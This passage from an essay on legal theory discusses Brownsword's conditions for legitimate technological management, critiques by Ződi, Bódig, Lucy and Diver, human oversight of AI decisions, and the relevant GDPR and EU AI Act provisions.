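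Legitimacy also depends on what counts as part of the commons. Brownsword includes protection against assault, yet discusses driverless cars mainly as a matter of acceptable risk, even though a speed limiter also saves lives. The limiter has a claim to the highest priority if road deaths threaten the conditions of existence, but belongs with ordinary compromises if only threats to whole populations count. The proposal to keep rules for serious crime raises the same difficulty more sharply, because Brownsword says some communities may regard that area of moral choice as part of the commons, while potential victims can say the same about their safety.

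A partial solution would be to compare the measure with the best alternative that leaves people a choice, as with the seat-belt interlock, and to remove the choice only when survival depends on the difference between them. This would settle many cases, since regulators can often protect people in less restrictive ways. It would not help where only the restrictive measure worked.

### Who would enforce the conditions

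Brownsword would have courts review technological measures. Lawyers have traditionally valued coherence, meaning that legal doctrine should be consistent and new cases should fit its existing categories. Under his "new coherentism", judges would ask whether a measure is consistent with the commons, then with the community's values and its agreed procedures. Someone challenging a limiter could argue that the ministry had no authority to impose it or had failed to hold the required debate.

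Courts are well suited to checking authority and procedure, but less suited to protecting the commons. They usually wait for someone to bring a case, and Brownsword says they typically lack the resources and mandate to assess risks. In the 2025 article on five conversations, he says courts would ideally refer questions about risks to the commons to a specialised body. Until one exists, he argues, any person or group should be able to raise these questions before any court, which arguably has a responsibility to decide them.

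Brownsword applies this to a 2024 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights, which found that Switzerland's inadequate response to climate change had violated the right to respect for private life. He prefers the majority's view to the dissent, but thinks the court should have said openly that it was protecting a precondition of all human rights. He makes a similar criticism of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which does not distinguish recognised human rights from the conditions they depend on. If it did, people who fear that AI threatens human existence would not have to present their case as one about privacy or data protection.

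This would give judges considerable power. They would enforce conditions whose content Brownsword expects to be controversial, even if no legislature had adopted them. He would reply that a community cannot legitimately vote to destroy the basis of its own existence. That reply is strong when a catastrophe is imminent but weaker when the dispute is about how much choice people need to remain moral agents.

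A national technology body could review new measures before anyone had to sue. Brownsword notes that the UK has no standard procedure for this. After the first birth through in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the government set up a committee under Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984, and Parliament passed legislation in 1990. People often cite this as good practice, but the process from committee to legislation took most of a decade and did not become standard. Brownsword wants a permanent body to guard against harm to the commons, direct technology towards urgent needs and help the public decide what kind of society it wants. He mentions the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a possible model. Its remit was to analyse risks, set out best practice and advise on action. A body with only those powers could inform the debate that the third condition requires, but could not stop a ministry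 that ignored its advice.

Threats to the commons also cross borders, so Brownsword considers new international laws and an agency independent of short-term politics. He would confine the agency to protecting the commons, because international bodies with several aims often put trade first. Yet he expects powerful states to block measures they dislike and rogue states to ignore them. In the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, he says that changing institutions will not be enough without a shared commitment to global stewardship. If a powerful state decided to engineer the climate alone, the agency could declare that the state had no commons licence, but other states would have to be willing to act on that finding.

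## Objections from other legal theorists and the case of AI

### Whether control by design is new

Brownsword's conditions are worth adding to the law only if control by design poses a problem that existing law cannot handle. Ződi and Bódig think he and like-minded scholars exaggerate its novelty. They argue that legal theorists tend to picture law as crime, contract, property and negligence, where people largely decide for themselves how to comply and courts deal with failures afterwards. But modern states also rely on "compliance regulation", which prescribes in advance what people must do, often step by step. For example, a safety regulation may require a building's owner to install a fire alarm of a certain specification, while negligence law requires the owner to take reasonable care.

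Governments introduced such regulations on a large scale in the 1960s and 1970s. They are easy to turn into checklists and then into software. At first the software helps people comply. A regulator may then make it compulsory, and once it prevents any deviation, nobody needs to state the obligation. On this account, a speed limiter is the latest step in a long development. Institutions drive that development as much as inventions do, because voters keep demanding regulation while governments struggle to pay for enforcement and expertise.

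Ződi and Bódig also object to the term "non-normative". Brownsword's favourite illustration is an imaginary golf club called Westways, which he describes again in his 2024 article on the governance dilemma. Members damage the greens with their golf carts. The club introduces a fine, but some members treat it as the price of driving where they like. It installs cameras, but members bribe the man watching the monitors with beer. Finally, it modifies the carts so that they stop before they reach a green. For Brownsword, the club is no longer signalling what members ought to do. Ződi and Bódig reply that somebody still decides where the carts stop, and that person is subject to rules and expectations. The norm now applies to whoever configures the cart instead of the golfer, so calling the measure non-normative without saying for whom is misleading.

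This is a fair correction, but Brownsword could accept most of it. Ződi and Bódig acknowledge that he had noticed the shift towards designers himself. He could add that a norm addressed to a car manufacturer gives the driver nothing to weigh, dispute or break, and that his conditions are meant to protect the driver's position. He has not made this reply to them directly. He comes closest in his 2025 article on five conversations, published shortly before theirs, where he says that lawyers need not agonise over whether code is law because they can study both as kinds of governance.

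William Lucy, in *The Death of Law*, sees a much sharper break. He predicts that law's characteristic way of judging people, by general standards that ignore most of their personal circumstances, will die out before 2061. Ződi and Bódig call this premature. Yet Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, agrees that technological management is old, since fences and safes are examples of it. In his view, networked devices and AI can now apply it almost everywhere, often without people noticing.

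The practical question is whether existing law protects people when technology reduces their options. If drivers could challenge a speed limiter through judicial review or product-safety law as effectively as they can contest a speeding fine, lawyers would already have the concepts they need. Brownsword's case for new conditions would be stronger if courts kept dismissing such challenges because nobody had ordered the drivers to do anything. Online platforms provide some evidence for both sides. Ződi and Bódig note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to run a complaints procedure and give reasons for their decisions, so ordinary legislation can regulate control by design. But the Act leaves platforms to decide how far free expression extends under their own rules, and their users seldom encounter a court or regulator.

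### What happens to human agency

Lucy is more concerned with what people would lose. He separates agency from autonomy, which other writers often treat as the same thing. An agent knows something about the world, deliberates about it and has some control over how to act in it. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Lucy defines autonomy as the ability to step back from one's desires and decide which to act on. Someone who follows every impulse is therefore an agent but not autonomous, while someone who has chosen a life of pure contemplation, with other people providing food and shelter, is autonomous but hardly needs agency. People need both to carry out their considered choices.

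Law presupposes agency, because it is pointless to address rules to beings that cannot understand them or control what they do. Lucy says he could order his trees to drop their leaves on 14 October, but it would be silly. Technological management can control people without relying on their agency. Lucy imagines a country that replaces most of its private law with technology. Contracts execute themselves, geofences enforce property boundaries, self-driving cars never crash and a secure digital register settles who owns what. He thinks that if everything else stayed the same, there would be less human agency, since people would no longer decide whether to keep a contract or how carefully to drive.

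He considers several objections to this answer. One is that people might spend the time they save on more rewarding activities. He doubts this, because the companies leading these developments have shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. Another is that agency might pass to the machines, leaving the total unchanged. Lucy grants that AI systems can be agents in his undemanding sense, but he thinks the transfer would still be a loss, because people matter in their own right and machines are tools that matter only for what they do for people.

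It might also make no sense to speak of amounts of agency. Lucy answers with a method that the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter developed for measuring freedom. They list kinds of action that are possible in combination, then calculate

freedom = F / (F + U),

where F is the number of listed actions a person is free to perform and U is the number that other people prevent. In an example adapted from Carter, one person can walk down a street, take and drink a neighbour's orange juice, and walk away. A geofence keeps another person from the juice. The unrestricted walker can perform three of the three actions and scores 1, while the other can perform two and scores 2/3. Counting actions in a real society would be extremely difficult, though Lucy observes that a society that monitored everyone's movements would make it easier.

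Lucy concludes that a wholesale move to technological management would reduce human agency, at least in the forms people now know, and would endanger freedom and autonomy. His own method makes this less certain. A speed limiter takes one kind of action away from each driver, but a fatal crash takes every future action away from the victim, and Steiner and Carter count obstacles that other people create as losses of freedom. A limiter that saved enough lives could therefore increase total freedom. Lucy also admits that many of the lost opportunities would be opportunities to break the law. Losing them is regrettable only if agency has value even when people use it badly, and he does not argue for that view.

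Brownsword's concern does not depend on how many actions are open to people. Shannon Vallor's imagined Athenians, who behave well without being able to say why, are agents by Lucy's definition, and they might have a great many actions open to them. They lack something closer to autonomy, because they do not examine their reasons. Brownsword could therefore accept Lucy's conclusion and add that a community might keep plenty of agency and still lose moral agency. In his 2024 article, however, he says more bluntly that people who can do only the right thing are not acting as agents, although they may accept this for the sake of safety, as they do at airports.

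Vallor's Athenians are an imperfect guide to the effects of limiters. They live under laws, so rules can produce unthinking good behaviour too, and a city that debated its laws and taught ethics might avoid the problem. Researchers could test the prediction by asking people to judge unfamiliar moral cases and explain their answers. If people who had lived for years with extensive technological management explained their answers as well as similar people who had not, there would be less reason to expect Vallor's story to come true.

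### Reaching the people who write code

A community that knew what it wanted to protect would still have to get its decision into the software. Diver doubts that public deliberation can do this, because private firms write much of the code that shapes daily life and almost anyone can write more. By the time a court or the public examines a product, users may take its defaults for granted, its workings may be hard to discover, and developers may have to patch finished code. Diver therefore wants standards that apply during software design, and says that firms should not release code that fails to meet them.

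The standards concern what a product lets its users do, whatever its commercial purpose. Users should have real choices about how it treats them. They should be able to find out who made it, what it is for and what it is doing, and to contest it, if necessary in court. Diver also wants designers to add pauses where human judgement matters, because software can act before its user has grasped what is about to happen. Android phones, for example, request each permission when an app needs it rather than all at installation. Twitter began asking users whether they wanted to read an article before they shared it.

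In a footnote, Diver suggests that Brownsword's regulatory margin might take the form of delay when applied to design. But the margin gives a community time to decide whether to remove a choice, whereas delay gives a user time to make a choice that the software has left open. A speed limiter could warn the driver that it was about to cut in, but if the driver could not refuse, the pause would only serve as a notice. If the driver could refuse, the limiter would no longer be technological management by Brownsword's test. Delay is therefore useful for apps and online contracts, where people may act without noticing, but does little about measures that remove choice altogether.

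Brownsword addresses private power in his eighth condition, which requires public scrutiny of private uses of technological management. According to Diver, Brownsword suggested in 2016 that firms might submit to "special procedures possibly akin to applications for planning permission". If nobody had approved a measure in advance, people would need a way to challenge it afterwards. Diver's doubts about small firms also apply here, but a carmaker already needs official approval before it can sell a new model.

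Brownsword could reply that good design does not settle whether a product should exist, and that his worry about measures accumulating applies to well-designed products too. Public authority is also still needed to impose the design standards on firms that would rather sell a quicker product. Lucy considers the complaint about private control partly misplaced, because private bodies govern by rules as well. That is true, but a customer can break a shop's rule and argue about it later, which is harder to do with a locked door.

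The two proposals can work together, since the public can scrutinize a restriction to decide whether it is acceptable, and design standards can help users understand and contest it. Regulators who had to choose where to spend their effort could apply design standards to some products and public scrutiny to others, then compare how often users understood a restriction, challenged it and got it changed.

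### Human oversight when machines do better

Diver and Brownsword give some role to a "human in the loop", a person who makes or confirms a decision that a machine could make alone. The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu doubts that this helps when machines outperform people, and Brownsword concedes that the point is moot.

Suppose an AI system decides 2 benefit claims in 100 wrongly, while an official working alone gets 10 wrong. If the official overrides the system whenever they disagree, every final decision is the official's own, and the errors rise from 2 to 10. If the official always defers to the system, the errors stay at 2. The official's review reduces errors only if they can tell which of the system's answers are wrong, perhaps because a claimant has explained something that was missing from the file.

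The case for keeping people involved is stronger where a decision requires more than accuracy. In the 2024 article, Brownsword points out that judges do more than predict outcomes. They find facts, interpret contested concepts and work out which rule applies. He discusses the 2016 case of *State v. Loomis*, in which a Wisconsin court ruled out probation partly because a software tool had rated the defendant as likely to reoffend. The state's supreme court held that judges could consider such a rating but not rely on it for the sentence. Brownsword wonders whether judges can consider a rating without relying on it in practice.

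He is more open to automation for minor offences that require no proof of intent and usually lead to a fine. He also asks whether it would be enough for one AI system to decide a case and another to produce the kind of reasons a judge would give. It would not be enough if reasons are meant to explain the decision, because the second system's account could be convincing but unrelated to how the first reached its result.

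Brownsword expects that, for some time, people will set limits on governance by technology according to what they trust the technology to do. The demand that AI be "human-centric" might become a real constraint only when machines are much smarter. AI has advanced so quickly since he wrote this that the question is now pressing. Once a machine does a job better than a human, a community that still wants a human to do it needs a reason other than performance.

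Brownsword thinks a human-centric approach must put the commons first, which may go deeper than the EU's emphasis on human rights. In *Law's Imperfect Governance* (2025), he warns that technological solutions may diminish the importance of humans and their agency. In *Technology As Regulation*, he expects resistance where tools violate dignity or privacy, where people distrust the tools or their promoters, and where applications are not human-centric. He is predicting how people will react, and their reactions could be mistaken. In *Law, Technology and Governance* (2025), he proposes to judge both law and technology by a general idea of good governance. By that standard, nobody could reject an AI system merely because it is not law, or excuse a poor official merely for being human.

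### Comparison with European law

EU legislation partly matches several of Brownsword's conditions, although the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, generally bans fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent or authorised by legislation. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

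This is close to the appeal to a human that Brownsword suggests some communities might value. But Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals, so it might cover a speed limiter that set each driver's cap from their accident record, but probably not one that capped every car at the same speed.

Articles 14 and 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, impose duties at the design stage, as Diver recommends. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The last requirement partly addresses Liu's doubt, but knowing about the bias does not enable a reviewer to spot an error that a better-performing machine has missed. Article 14 also gives the power to intervene to whoever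 oversees the system, not to the person affected by it, such as the passenger whom Brownsword imagines taking control of a driverless car.

Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It closely matches Brownsword's suggested right to know whether one is dealing with a robot. His seventh condition is broader because it requires notice of any technological management, including management by simple devices without AI. None of the three articles requires a community to debate a measure before adopting it, or limits the measure to what a rule could have required.

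As adopted, the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the main starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Trials could show whether this kind of oversight works. An agency could compare the errors made by an AI system alone, officials alone and officials reviewing the system, and record how often the reviewers caught real mistakes. If they caught few, the right to a human decision would have to rest on dignity, or on a wish to be judged by someone who can answer for the judgement. The community would then know roughly how many extra errors it was accepting to keep that right.
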